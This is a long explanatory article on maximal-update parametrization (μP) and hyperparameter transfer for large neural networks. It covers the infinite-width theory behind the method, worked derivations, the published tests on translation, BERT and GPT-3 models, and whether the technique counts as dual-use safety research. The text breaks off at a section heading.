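# Maximal-update parametrization in industry: a dual-use case from deep learning theory

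## What is hyperparameter transfer, and in what sense could it be dual-use?

Hyperparameter transfer means choosing the training settings for a large neural network by experimenting on a small one and copying the result. Maximal-update parametrization, usually written μP, is meant to make the copying work by specifying how a network's starting weights and learning rates should change as its layers get wider. The rule came out of Tensor Programs, Greg Yang's mathematical theory of infinitely wide networks, and in 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI tested it on a version of the language model GPT-3. Fairly abstract mathematics thus became a tool for building large language models more cheaply. This matters to anyone who worries about the pace of AI, because one common argument for such theory is that understanding networks will help make them safe.

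### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, which make up nearly all of the network's parameters. In a language model, the input is text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the output is a prediction of the next token. Training corrects the weights in many small steps, using a method called gradient descent. In each step, the network makes predictions in the forward pass, and the software scores them with a loss, a number that is high when the predictions are poor. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if any one weight moved slightly. Finally, the software shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

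The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. In the simplest version, a weight w becomes w − ηg, where g is its gradient and η is the learning rate. If the loss is w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, the gradient is w itself, and each step multiplies w by 1 − η. At η = 0.001 the weight barely moves. At η = 0.1 it shrinks by a tenth per step and soon gets close to zero. At η = 2.1 every step multiplies it by −1.1, so it jumps past the minimum and lands further away each time, and the loss grows without limit, which is called divergence. Real networks have billions of weights and a much more complicated loss, but the same trade-off between slow progress and divergence applies.

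The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses before training and that the network does not learn from data. Another is the initialization, the random values at which the weights start. The most important property of these values is their scale. A unit in a wide layer adds up thousands of random terms, and a sum of 4,096 of them is typically 64 times as large as a single term, so the starting weights have to be smaller in wider layers. Standard parametrization (SP), the default in common software, keeps these sums from growing with width at the start of training but not afterwards.

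Width is the number of units in a network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output, and depth is the number of layers. Batch size is the amount of data that the network processes before each correction. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which mildly discourages the network from memorizing the training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and was trained with batches of 3.2 million tokens, a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00006. The smallest model in the same family, with a width of 768, had a learning rate ten times higher. Settings that suit one size of network do not suit another.

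### Why nobody tunes a large model at full size

Finding good settings means trying some, and every trial is a training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated the cost of a run by counting operations. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The backward pass takes about twice as much work, another 4. Training compute C is therefore roughly

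C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model of 6.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens this comes to 6 × (6.7 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Brown and colleagues list the same figure for the GPT-3 model of that size, and 3.14 × 10²³ for the full one. The rule leaves out part of the attention operation, in which the network compares tokens with one another. They put that at usually less than a tenth of the total.

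Researchers disagree somewhat about which parameters to count in N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers, but DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. The choice affects compute estimates for small trial runs more than those for the large run. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the embedding table at width 4,096 holds some 206 million parameters, or 3% of a 6.7-billion-parameter model. At width 256 it holds 13 million, about a third of a 40-million-parameter model.

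Suppose a developer wants to try five values for each of four hyperparameters, which makes 625 combinations. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with every combination would take 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 24 times the compute used to train the largest GPT-3 model. Sampling the combinations at random requires fewer runs, but even twenty samples would take twenty times as much compute as the run they are supposed to improve.

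For the largest training runs, a developer may not have enough compute for a second attempt. The BigScience collaboration, which built the open multilingual model BLOOM, had one million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta got at most 147 trillion FLOP per second out of each A100 while training a model as large as GPT-3. At that speed, a run with GPT-3's compute takes around 590,000 chip-hours, so BigScience had enough for one such run but not two.

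### Copying, extrapolating and guessing

After OpenAI published GPT-3's settings, other developers took the easiest option and reused them. Meta built OPT as an open counterpart to GPT-3, and for every size up to 13 billion parameters Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's learning rates unchanged. For the 175-billion-parameter model they chose 0.00012, twice OpenAI's value. The loss diverged during training, and the team recovered by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continuing at a lower rate. They did not establish whether the doubled rate caused the divergence, and they changed several other things during the run, including (briefly) the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. The episode illustrates how much manual adjustment a run of this size could need.

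In their guide to μP, the research group EleutherAI and the chip maker Cerebras describe borrowing hyperparameters from earlier models as common, but object that it also passes on poor tuning. Developers can afford less tuning for larger models, so the borrowed values are probably worst for the largest models, where poor tuning wastes the most money. A team with a new architecture or optimizer has no earlier values to borrow.

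BigScience combined copying with small experiments. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, started from GPT-3's hyperparameters and compared design choices on models of 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of BLOOM's eventual 176 billion. They acknowledged that this size was a compromise between cost and the likelihood that their conclusions would carry over to larger models. In one comparison, adding a normalization step after the embedding layer lowered average accuracy on their benchmarks from 43.46% to 42.24%. The step was meant to improve stability, but instability is mainly a problem in models above 100 billion parameters, so the small runs could measure the loss in accuracy but not any gain in stability.

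Others fitted a formula. For most of their runs Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate by a rule of thumb:

learning rate ≈ 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × ln N.

The learning-rate formula in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives about 0.0003 at 1.5 billion parameters, near the top of the range studied. It reaches zero at roughly 12 billion parameters and is negative for GPT-3, which would make gradient descent increase the loss. The paper notes that the formula breaks down above 10 billion parameters and expects that it could be improved. It also suggests that the best learning rate may depend on width, through the scale of the initialization, which turned out to be a good guess.

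A wrong guess can make a training run visibly diverge, but it can also do damage that goes unnoticed. With a learning rate three times too low, a run may finish without incident and yield a somewhat worse model than the same compute could have produced. Nobody finds out, because revealing the mistake would take a second run that costs as much as the first. Mistakes at this scale tend to go uncorrected. When Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, they judged retraining infeasible because of the cost.

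### From proxy to target

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, called the practice of guessing large-model settings from small models "hit-or-miss at best". They trained small image classifiers under standard parametrization at widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten over that range. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest when training didn't diverge. On a translation task, they tried 64 combinations of settings on a model a quarter as wide as the full model, but training diverged when they used the best combination on the full model.

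Their remedy keeps the small experiments but changes the units in which the developer writes the settings. They explain the idea with a toy problem. A developer adds up n random numbers with mean zero and variance one, multiplies the total by a constant c, and looks for the c that gives the best score on some measure. The total typically has a size of about √n. If the score is best when the product has a size of about 2, then the best c is 0.2 for n = 100 and 0.02 for n = 10,000. Copying 0.2 to the larger problem makes the product ten times too big. If the developer instead writes c as α/√n and tunes α, the best α is 2 in both problems, so the value found on the small problem is also best for the large one.

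In a neural network, n corresponds to the width and c to a hyperparameter such as the learning rate. μP is the corresponding change of units for the whole network, with different powers of the width for different kinds of layer. In μTransfer, a developer sets up the large model (the target) under μP, tunes a narrower version of it (the proxy), and copies the settings to the target without retuning. The compute needed for tuning then depends on the size of the proxy, not the target. In the GPT-3 test, tuning used 7% as much compute as the final run.

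The theory covers changes in width. For changes in depth, batch size and training length, Yang and colleagues relied on experiments with Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. They did not claim that weight decay transfers, because the right amount depends on the data as well as the model. For the method to be useful, the best settings must stop changing at a modest width while the model itself keeps improving with width, since otherwise nobody would need the large model. They observed this in their experiments but left the reason as an open question.

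### What would make it dual-use

The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods and knowledge with both civilian and military applications. In AI safety, knowledge is dual-use if it can help make AI systems safer and can also help developers build powerful ones faster. A capabilities externality is a gain in general AI capability from work done for safety or understanding. Economists use "externality" for a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as pollution. Capability here includes training efficiency, because a developer who saves compute on one model can use it to train a stronger one.

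The second term fits μP imperfectly. By 2022 faster development was an advertised benefit, not a side effect. In Microsoft's blog post *µTransfer*, the researchers wrote that the technique "can accelerate research on enormous neural networks". The term fits the earlier Tensor Programs papers better. Yang and colleagues presented the tuning method as the first major practical benefit of the theory in those papers, so the externality, if there was one, was that the theory led to the tool.

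Whether μP is a dual-use case in the full sense depends on three tests.

Hyperparameter transfer produces a **capability gain** only if it gives developers a better model for the same compute, or an equally good one for less, and they use it on models that matter.

**A safety gain.** To be dual-use, the knowledge that improves training must also help someone foresee, understand or control what a network does. Fewer failed runs don't meet this condition, because they help any developer with any purpose. Better predictability is a stronger candidate. EleutherAI argues that under μP the results of small models forecast those of large ones more closely, which could help people identify a dangerous model before anyone trains it. The same forecast could equally help a company estimate what its next investment will buy. The gain must therefore favour safety over capability in some identifiable way,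 or every improvement in training would qualify. If μP doesn't meet this condition, it is ordinary capabilities research that, unusually, came from deep learning theory.

**The theory must have made a difference.** The mathematics must have produced something that would not have come anyway at about the same time. This is the hardest of the three to judge, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the theory. Engineers already had part of the pattern. Across the GPT-3 family, the learning rate falls tenfold as the width grows sixteenfold, and Kaplan and colleagues had suspected the role of width in 2020. If trial and error would have led to the full rule a year later, the theory is responsible for only one year of savings, however large the savings have been since. Any contribution it made to safety should be judged in the same way.

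## How did a theory of infinitely wide networks yield a tuning rule?

A network with 50 hidden units is hard to describe mathematically because every unit matters, but in a network with 50,000, the peculiarities of single units largely average out. Theorists therefore study the infinite-width limit, the behaviour that a network approaches as its hidden layers widen without bound. For more than twenty years, their results mostly concerned untrained networks. The tuning rule came from work by Greg Yang and Edward Hu, who extended the limit to networks that change their internal representations as they learn.

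### From random networks to kernels

In the mid-1990s Radford Neal studied a network with one hidden layer and random weights. Its output is a sum with one term per hidden unit, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent random terms follows a Gaussian distribution. In an infinitely wide network, the outputs for any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, which makes the network a type of random function called a Gaussian process. A single function, the kernel, describes this process by giving the covariance of the outputs for any two inputs. Lee et al. and Matthews et al. extended this result to deep networks in 2018. *Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) showed that it holds for practically every architecture in use, including networks with attention and normalization layers.

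Around 2016, Ben Poole, Samuel Schoenholz and others in and around Google Brain put the same kind of averaging to practical use. They studied how far a signal travels through a deep random network by tracking the similarity of two inputs from layer to layer. If the initial weights were too small, all inputs ended up looking alike, and if they were too large, even very similar inputs drifted apart. Deep networks trained best near the border between these regimes. This gave usable guidance on initialization but little insight into what happens once the weights start to change. Before beginning Tensor Programs, Yang wrote two papers with Schoenholz in this line of research.

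Arthur Jacot and colleagues brought training into the picture in 2018. In a very wide network so many weights contribute to the output that each needs to move only a tiny distance to correct it. Over such distances the output is practically a linear function of the weights, and gradient descent on one example at a time simplifies to

f_new(x) = f_old(x) − η K(x, x′) χ.

Here x′ is the training example, η the learning rate, and χ the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which determines how much a correction on x′ also shifts the prediction on x. The kernel depends on the architecture and doesn't change during training. Training with a fixed kernel is called the kernel regime, and it amounts to linear regression on fixed features.

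The NTK settled several old questions about why large networks train and generalize, but it has a serious gap as a model of what practitioners do. In the NTK limit, the activations of hidden units change by about 1/√n during training, where n is the width, so at infinite width they don't change at all. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, illustrated the consequence with Word2Vec, an early method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it. The lists for American cities and states remained essentially random in the NTK limit, but cities and states separated into groups in a limit that allows feature learning. Yang and Hu also proved that pretraining in the NTK limit is useless for a later task, even if the developer then trains the whole network on that task. Language models depend on pretraining, so the NTK limit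 can't describe them.

The gap also appears at ordinary widths. In *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) started with an image classifier of width 64. Widening it raised the test loss under the scaling that leads to the NTK limit, but lowered it under μP.

For networks with a single hidden layer, theorists already had an alternative. In 2018 Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, and separately Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, treated the hidden units as a large population of interacting particles, as physicists treat a gas. In this mean-field limit, the features do change during training. A short calculation by Atanasov and colleagues shows that dividing the output of an NTK-style network by another √n is enough to get from the NTK limit to the mean-field one. They multiply the output by a factor α and set the learning rate in proportion to 1/α² to keep training stable.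 One step of training then changes the hidden activations by about 1/(α√n). The change is larger when α is smaller because the weights must move further to produce the same correction to the output. With α = 1 the change shrinks toward zero as the network widens, and with α = 1/√n it stays the same size.

Deeper networks were harder to analyze. Several groups proposed mean-field limits for them, but Yang and Hu point out that these limits did not cover the Gaussian initialization that practitioners use, and that some of the alternative initializations kept the network from moving away from its starting point.

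### What a Tensor Program is

Yang's framework represents a network's calculations as a Tensor Program, a list of instructions of two basic kinds: multiply a vector by a matrix, or apply a function to each entry of one or more vectors. The forward and backward passes can both be written this way. Training only alternates between them and adds up the results, so a whole training run is also a Tensor Program.

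The Master Theorem describes what such a program does when the matrices start with random Gaussian entries and the width goes to infinity. The entries of each vector behave like independent draws from a single distribution, and a mechanical rule derives that distribution from those of the vectors computed earlier. Any average over the n entries converges to the corresponding expected value. A theorist can thus replace a layer of thousands of units with one random variable and update that variable step by step as training proceeds.

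The difficult part of the rule concerns reuse of the same random numbers. The forward pass multiplies by a weight matrix W, and the backward pass multiplies by its transpose Wᵀ, which has the same entries rearranged. If W is random with entries of variance 1/n, and we apply Wᵀ and then W to a vector of ones, each entry of the result has mean 1, because the calculation includes a sum of squared entries of W, and squares do not cancel. If the two matrices were independent, each entry would be Gaussian with mean zero. The Master Theorem includes a correction term for this dependence. Using the central limit theorem alone would give the wrong distribution after the first training step.

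The early papers in the series applied the method to untrained networks and then to the NTK. The fourth, by Yang and Hu, applied it to the entire training process, which they say was the original motive for the series.

### Sorting the possible scalings

With a method for computing limits, Yang and Hu could ask which limits exist. They considered every rule that scales a network by powers of its width, and called such a rule an abc-parametrization after its three kinds of exponent:

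- each weight matrix is a trainable matrix multiplied by n^(−a);
- the trainable entries start as Gaussians with variance n^(−2b);
- the learning rate is ηn^(−c), where η doesn't depend on the width.

The exponents a and b can differ between layers. Different combinations of exponents can produce the same trained network, because raising every a by some amount is offset by lowering every b by that amount and c by twice that amount.

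Most combinations are useless. If the learning rate shrinks too slowly with width, activations or outputs grow without limit, and Yang and Hu call the parametrization unstable. If the rate shrinks too fast, the function that the network computes never changes, and they call it trivial. For the rest, one number decides what kind of limit results. It is an exponent r, such that training changes the activations of the last hidden layer by an amount of order n^(−r):

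r = min(a_out + b_out, 2a_out + c) + c − 1 + m,

where m is the smallest value of 2a among the layers before the output, after adding 1 for the input layer. The table works this out for a network with at least two hidden layers.

| | SP with learning rate ∝ 1/n | NTK parametrization | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (input, hidden, output) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | −½, 0, ½ |
| b (input, hidden, output) | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½ |
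| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Limit | kernel regime | kernel regime | feature learning |

If r = 0, the features move at every width. If r is positive, they stay fixed in the limit, and Yang and Hu proved that training then follows a kernel equation like Jacot's. They call this result the Dynamical Dichotomy. Every stable, nontrivial abc-parametrization either learns features in the limit or ends up in the kernel regime, never both. Standard parametrization is unstable in the limit with a constant learning rate, and with the largest stable rate, proportional to 1/n, it is in the kernel regime. Ordinary networks under standard parametrization still learn features because their width is finite.

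Even with r = 0, some layers may not learn. Dividing SP's output by √n while keeping the learning rate constant achieves r = 0, but the input layer then hardly changes in a wide network. μP, which also rescales the input layer, is called "maximal update" because every weight matrix changes as much as it can without causing a blow-up. Yang and Hu proved that it is the only stable abc-parametrization, up to the equivalences above, that does this and also lets the initial output weights keep their influence.

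They tested the feature-learning limit on Word2Vec and on Omniglot, where a model has to recognize handwritten characters from a few examples. On both, the infinitely wide network outperformed the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks came closer to it as they got wider. They computed the limit using a shortcut for linear networks with one hidden layer, so these results support the theory in a case much simpler than a language model.

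### One step of training, worked out

A network of that simple kind is enough to derive the rule. *Tensor Programs V* contains the example. The network takes a single number x and has n hidden units and no nonlinear functions:

f(x) = VᵀUx = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ)x.

U holds the input weights and V the output weights. Under SP, the entries of U start with variance 1 and those of V with variance 1/n. The products VᵢUᵢ are negative as often as positive, so they largely cancel, and the output starts at a size of about 1 at any width.

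The effect of each weight on the output is proportional to its partner in the other layer. One step of gradient descent therefore gives

V′ = V + θU and U′ = U + θV, with θ = −ηχx.

The number θ combines the learning rate, the error signal and the input, and doesn't depend on the width. For x = 1, multiplying out gives the new output:

V′ᵀU′ = VᵀU + θUᵀU + θVᵀV + θ²UᵀV.

The trouble comes from UᵀU. It is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is close to n.

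μP changes the starting variance of V to 1/n², divides the learning rate of V by n and multiplies that of U by n. The step becomes V′ = V + (θ/n)U and U′ = U + θnV, and the new output is

V′ᵀU′ = VᵀU + (θ/n)UᵀU + θnVᵀV + θ²UᵀV.

Now the factor 1/n cancels the growth of UᵀU. VᵀV is a sum of n squares that average 1/n², which makes 1/n, and the factor n brings it back to 1. With θ = 0.1, the terms have roughly these sizes:

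| Term | SP, n = 256 | SP, n = 8,192 | μP, n = 256 | μP, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting output VᵀU | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Term with UᵀU | 25.6 | 819.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Term with VᵀV | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Term with θ² | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |

Under SP, a step meant to correct an error of about 1 moves the output by 26 in the narrow network and by more than 800 in the wide one. Under μP, it moves the output by about 0.2 in both. No term grows with the width, and the two terms responsible for learning stay the same size.

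A single learning rate can't fix SP, because SP makes the layers learn at the wrong speeds relative to each other. If a developer divides SP's learning rate by n, the output moves by about 0.1 at both widths, but nearly all of that movement comes from changes in V. The entries of U start at a size of about 1 and move by roughly 0.00002 at width 256 and 0.0000001 at width 8,192. The input layer has in effect stopped learning, so the network is back in the kernel regime. Under μP, the entries of U move by about 0.1 at either width.

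The reason is how sums of random terms grow. By the central limit theorem, a sum of n random terms with mean zero has a typical size of √n, as in the earlier toy problem. If the mean isn't zero, the terms don't cancel, and by the law of large numbers the sum is of order n. Initial weights are independent of the signals they multiply, so their sums grow like √n, and SP's initialization compensates for exactly that. Gradient descent then adds to each weight a piece of the signal that the weight will multiply on the next pass. In the example, it adds a small multiple of U to V, which then multiplies U again. The resulting terms no longer average to zero, so their sums grow like n. A change in the weights as large as the initial weights would have √n times their effect, which is 16 times at width 256 and about 91 times at width 8,192. In a hidden layer, initial weights should therefore have a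 size of about 1/√n, and the changes to them a size of about 1/n.

For this small network, the Master Theorem gives the whole training run as well as the sizes. Under μP at infinite width, the entries of U and nV remain mixtures of their starting values, so four numbers describe training, and the infinite network is easier to simulate than one with a hundred units. A and B are the coefficients of the original nV and the original U in the current nV, and C and D are the corresponding coefficients in the current U. They start at A = D = 1 and B = C = 0. The output is (AC + BD)x, and each step adds θ(C, D) to (A, B) and θ(A, B) to (C, D). With x = 1, a target of 1, a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, the output goes from 0 to 0.2, which matches the table, and then to 0.36.

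### The rule in full

Yang and Hu derived μP for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of training on randomly chosen batches of data. But most developers of language models use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. *Tensor Programs V* added the scaling for Adam. In the table, n is the width, and "constant" means the setting doesn't change with n.

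| Setting | Rule | Input weights and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | SP | constant | 1/n | 1/n |
| | μP | constant | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Learning rate, SGD | SP | constant | constant | constant |
| | μP | n | constant | 1/n |
| Learning rate, Adam | SP | constant | constant | constant |
| | μP | constant | 1/n | 1/n |

The Adam rows are easier to understand than the SGD ones because Adam normalizes the gradient, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small its gradient. Hidden weights should change by about 1/n, so their learning rate is proportional to 1/n. Input weights should change by an amount that doesn't depend on width, so their rate stays constant. (An appendix to the paper gives n for input weights under Adam, which contradicts the paper's own table and looks like a slip.) Under SGD, the gradients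 for hidden and input weights shrink like 1/n. That is already right for the hidden layers, but the input layer's learning rate has to grow in proportion to n to offset it.

The table specifies how settings change with width, but not their values. A developer normally chooses a base width, say 256, at which μP and SP coincide, and replaces n with n/256. If an Adam learning rate of 0.01 works best at that width, then at width 8,192, which is 32 times larger, the hidden layers get a rate of about 0.0003 and the embedding layer keeps 0.01. Other versions of the table are equivalent, because a multiplier on a layer can replace part of the change in its initialization and learning rate. Microsoft's software package for μP uses a version that divides the output by the width, which allows a model to share one set of weights between its input and output layers, as many language models do.

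Transformers need one more change, in the attention layers. There, the network compares two tokens by multiplying a query vector with a key vector, entry by entry, and adding up the d products. The usual design divides the sum by √d, which is right at initialization, when queries and keys are unrelated and the sum grows like √d. Training makes them correlated, since the purpose of attention is to find matching pairs, and the sum then grows like d, so μP divides by d. For vectors with 64 entries, the two divisors differ by a factor of 8. A constant multiplier can make the two designs agree at the base size, so that they differ only when d changes.

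Mistakes are easy to make when every type of layer has its own rule, so *Tensor Programs V* recommends a test called coordinate checking. The developer trains networks of very different widths for a few steps, which takes little compute, and records the typical size of the entries in each layer's activations. If the implementation is correct, the sizes are about the same at all widths. In a Transformer trained with Adam under SP, the outputs and attention scores grew with width after a single step, while the changes in the word embeddings did not. Under μP, all three stayed level as width increased.

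One recommendation, to set the output weights to zero at the start of training, goes back to Neal's result. A μP network at initialization is still approximately a Gaussian process, and the variance of its output is proportional to 1/n. That variance is negligible in a wide model but not always in a narrow proxy, so the proxy can start training with noticeably different outputs. Setting the output weights to zero removes this mismatch, and the best settings for small and large models then agree more closely.

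### From a limit to a tuning rule

If a network approaches a definite limit as it widens, the loss it reaches with given hyperparameters also approaches a definite value. The curve of loss against learning rate therefore settles into a fixed shape with its lowest point in a fixed position, so the best learning rate should stay the same beyond some width.

SP with a learning rate proportional to 1/n also has an infinite-width limit, but *Tensor Programs V* argues that μP is the only abc-parametrization whose limit is useful for tuning. In the kernel regime, the limit can fail to predict how hyperparameters affect real networks. On Word2Vec, for example, the NTK learns nothing of value, so its hyperparameters have no effect, while in a finite network they matter a lot. Other feature-learning parametrizations leave some layer frozen in the limit, so the limit contains no information about how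 to set that layer's learning rate, which does matter at any finite width.

The paper's simplest test used image classifiers with two hidden layers, each trained for 20 passes over the data. Their best learning rate shifted about tenfold under SP between widths 256 and 8,192. Under μP, with a base width of 128, the best rate stayed the same from width 128 to width 8,192. At any fixed learning rate, wider μP networks did at least as well as narrower ones, which was not true under SP. Yang and Hu had earlier measured the largest learning rate at which similar networks would train. As they had predicted, it fell in proportion to 1/n under SP and was constant under μP. Between widths 256 and 8,192 that would be a 32-fold drop, larger than the shift in the best rate under SP.

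Settings transferred less well between widths when the networks used tanh, which squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. Activations fluctuate more in narrow networks, so they more often reach tanh's flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero. Narrow networks therefore get systematically smaller gradients than wide ones, which shifts their best settings. The paper recommends ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The theory predicts the infinite-width limit equally well for both functions, but how close a small proxy is to that limit depends on details such as the choice of function.

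With Transformers, μP did more than make the learning rate easier to find. At width 8,192, a μP model beat even an SP model whose learning rate the researchers had tuned at full size. This fits the two-layer calculation. SP's single learning rate has to be low enough to keep the outputs and attention scores from growing too large, and at that rate the word embeddings barely learn.

### A shorter derivation

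By 2023 Yang had moved to Elon Musk's company xAI. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) observed in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* that few people seemed to understand the principles behind μP, and they rederived μP with elementary linear algebra. Their argument uses the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

Consider a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs. If the entries of the incoming signal have a size of about 1, the signal has length √n_in. The outgoing signal should also have entries of about 1, and hence length √n_out. The weight matrix W must therefore lengthen the signal by a factor of √(n_out/n_in). For the layer to learn, one training step should also change the outgoing entries by an amount that doesn't depend on width, so the update ΔW must lengthen the signal by a factor of the same order. The condition is that

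‖W‖ and ‖ΔW‖ both scale like √(n_out/n_in).

A matrix stretches signals by its full spectral norm only in certain directions, so the argument works only if real signals lie near those directions. The update meets this condition when the network trains on a single example, because each entry of the gradient is then the product of an error signal on the output side and an activation on the input side. Such a matrix, called an outer product, stretches the activations that produced it by exactly its spectral norm. A random initial matrix stretches most signals by amounts comparable to its spectral norm, as long as it has at least as many outputs as inputs.

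The initial weights form a random n × n matrix, which has entries of size 1/√n when its spectral norm is about 1. The update is an outer product, which has entries of size 1/n at the same norm. The update's entries are therefore smaller by the factor of √n from the previous derivation, or about 91 at width 8,192, yet the update changes the layer's output by a comparable amount. The common remark that weights barely move in wide networks is true only of individual entries.

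The condition also replaces the separate columns of the scaling table with general formulas, so developers no longer have to decide which column a new type of layer belongs to. For SGD, the learning rate of every layer is proportional to n_out/n_in. This gives n for an input layer, a constant for a hidden layer and 1/n for an output layer, as before. The standard deviation of the initial weights is 1/√n_in, multiplied by √(n_out/n_in) if the layer has fewer outputs than inputs.

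Linear algebra gives the size of each quantity but cannot reproduce the training run of an infinitely wide network, whereas the four numbers above can for the simplest case. The argument also assumes that an update does not happen to cancel the existing weights, that the nonlinear functions roughly preserve the size of a signal, and that the contributions of different examples in a batch do not cancel each other. These assumptions are mild, and Yang and colleagues checked them on a small network.

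The remaining assumption, that the batch size stays fixed while the width grows, fits practice poorly. With batches as large as GPT-3's, the update could be a sum of thousands of unrelated outer products and so behave more like a random matrix. This didn't happen in an experiment on an image classifier of width 300. Even with large batches, the updates had an effective rank below 10, out of a possible 300, and remained aligned with the incoming signals. That is encouraging, but the network was tiny compared with language models.

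The derivation for Adam is not fully elementary either. Adam processes each entry of the gradient separately, and showing that the result still behaves like an outer product requires a fact from Tensor Programs about gradients in wide networks.

### Which steps have proofs

For SGD, Yang and Hu proved that the infinite-width limit exists under mild smoothness conditions. They proved their classification of parametrizations, including the uniqueness of μP, only for plain layered networks whose nonlinear function is tanh or a smoothed version of ReLU, though they expected it to hold more generally. Some condition on the function is necessary, because the dichotomy fails for certain linear networks. In 2022, the Adam rules had only a heuristic derivation, with a formal one promised. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) supplied the formal derivation, with a classification of parametrizations for adaptive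 optimizers and proofs of the corresponding limits.

All these theorems keep the number of training steps fixed while the width grows, so they describe networks whose width far exceeds their number of training steps. In large language models, the number of steps exceeds the width. At its full batch size, GPT-3 would need around 94,000 steps, nearly eight times its width, to process its 300 billion training tokens. *Tensor Programs V* acknowledges the mismatch in a footnote and cites its experiments, in which the rule worked anyway.

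The step from the infinite-width limit to tuning is weaker than the theorems it rests on. *Tensor Programs V* claims that transfer is guaranteed for sufficiently wide networks but does not estimate how wide that is, which a developer with a proxy of width 256 needs to know. There is good evidence that real networks come close to the limit. Atanasov and colleagues report that when image and language models of different widths were trained under μP, their loss curves and their outputs on individual test examples began to coincide at widths used in practice.

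This evidence supports the theory but raises a problem for the method, since μTransfer is useful only if the best hyperparameters converge faster than the network's predictions do as width grows. *Tensor Programs V* compares the hyperparameters to a coarse property of a physical system and the predictions to a fine one. In its experiments, the best settings for Transformers generally stabilized by a width of about 256, while in a separate test the loss kept improving up to width 32,768. The paper leaves open which other networks would show such a gap.

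## What did the test on GPT-3 show?

Only experiments could show whether a small proxy model is wide enough for its best settings to suit a much larger model. Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI tested this on a series of models, the largest being a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They presented the results at NeurIPS in 2021 and published the longer version of *Tensor Programs V* in March 2022. Microsoft had partnered with OpenAI because it expected the largest models to benefit most, since nobody could afford to tune them.

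### Translation, BERT and image recognition

In the smallest test, the target was a German-to-English translation model with 40 million parameters, and the proxy had a quarter of its width. With the same tuning budget, the researchers could test either 5 random combinations of settings on the target or 64 on the proxy. They repeated each search 25 times and scored the translations with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The median score was 35.33 with μTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. μTransfer helped more when a search was unlucky, with a 25th percentile of 35.27 compared with 33.62 for direct tuning. The translation software's default settings, which the researchers presumed to be heavily tuned, scored 35.40.

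Microsoft estimated that tuning on a narrow network needed about a tenth of the compute of tuning the wide network directly, across the budgets tested. When both methods tried the same number of hyperparameter combinations, direct tuning did slightly better, because results on a narrow network are a noisy predictor of results on a wide one. That gap closed as the number of combinations grew.

A second translation model, with 211 million parameters, was harder to tune directly. Each search had enough compute to try three hyperparameter combinations at full size, and two of the three searches diverged. The same compute was enough to try 64 combinations on a proxy with 15 million parameters. All three searches on the proxy succeeded, and their median score of 26.34 was close to the 26.40 of the default settings.

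The next target was BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. The proxy had 13 million parameters and was both shallower and narrower than BERT-large, which has 350 million. The researchers tried 256 combinations of six settings and trained each for 100,000 steps, a tenth of the full length. A step of BERT-large takes 22 times as much compute as a step of the proxy, so one full BERT-large run takes as much as 220 trials. The search therefore took about as much compute as 1.2 full runs, and the researchers used the same settings for the smaller BERT-base. With these settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 under the published settings. Its accuracy at recognizing duplicate questions rose from 90.9% to 91.4%.

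In these three tests the researchers also copied settings from a proxy under standard parametrization, and each time the large model diverged. This is the paper's best evidence that μP, and not just the extra tuning, made the difference. The effect was much smaller in image models. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers tuned a classifier at an eighth of its full width, then widened it with the same settings under each parametrization. Its accuracy was 77.16% under μP and 76.75% under standard parametrization, a gap of less than half a percentage point.

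The researchers chose the ranges for the BERT search to include the values implicit in the published model, so they knew roughly where good settings lay.

### The search on a 40-million-parameter proxy

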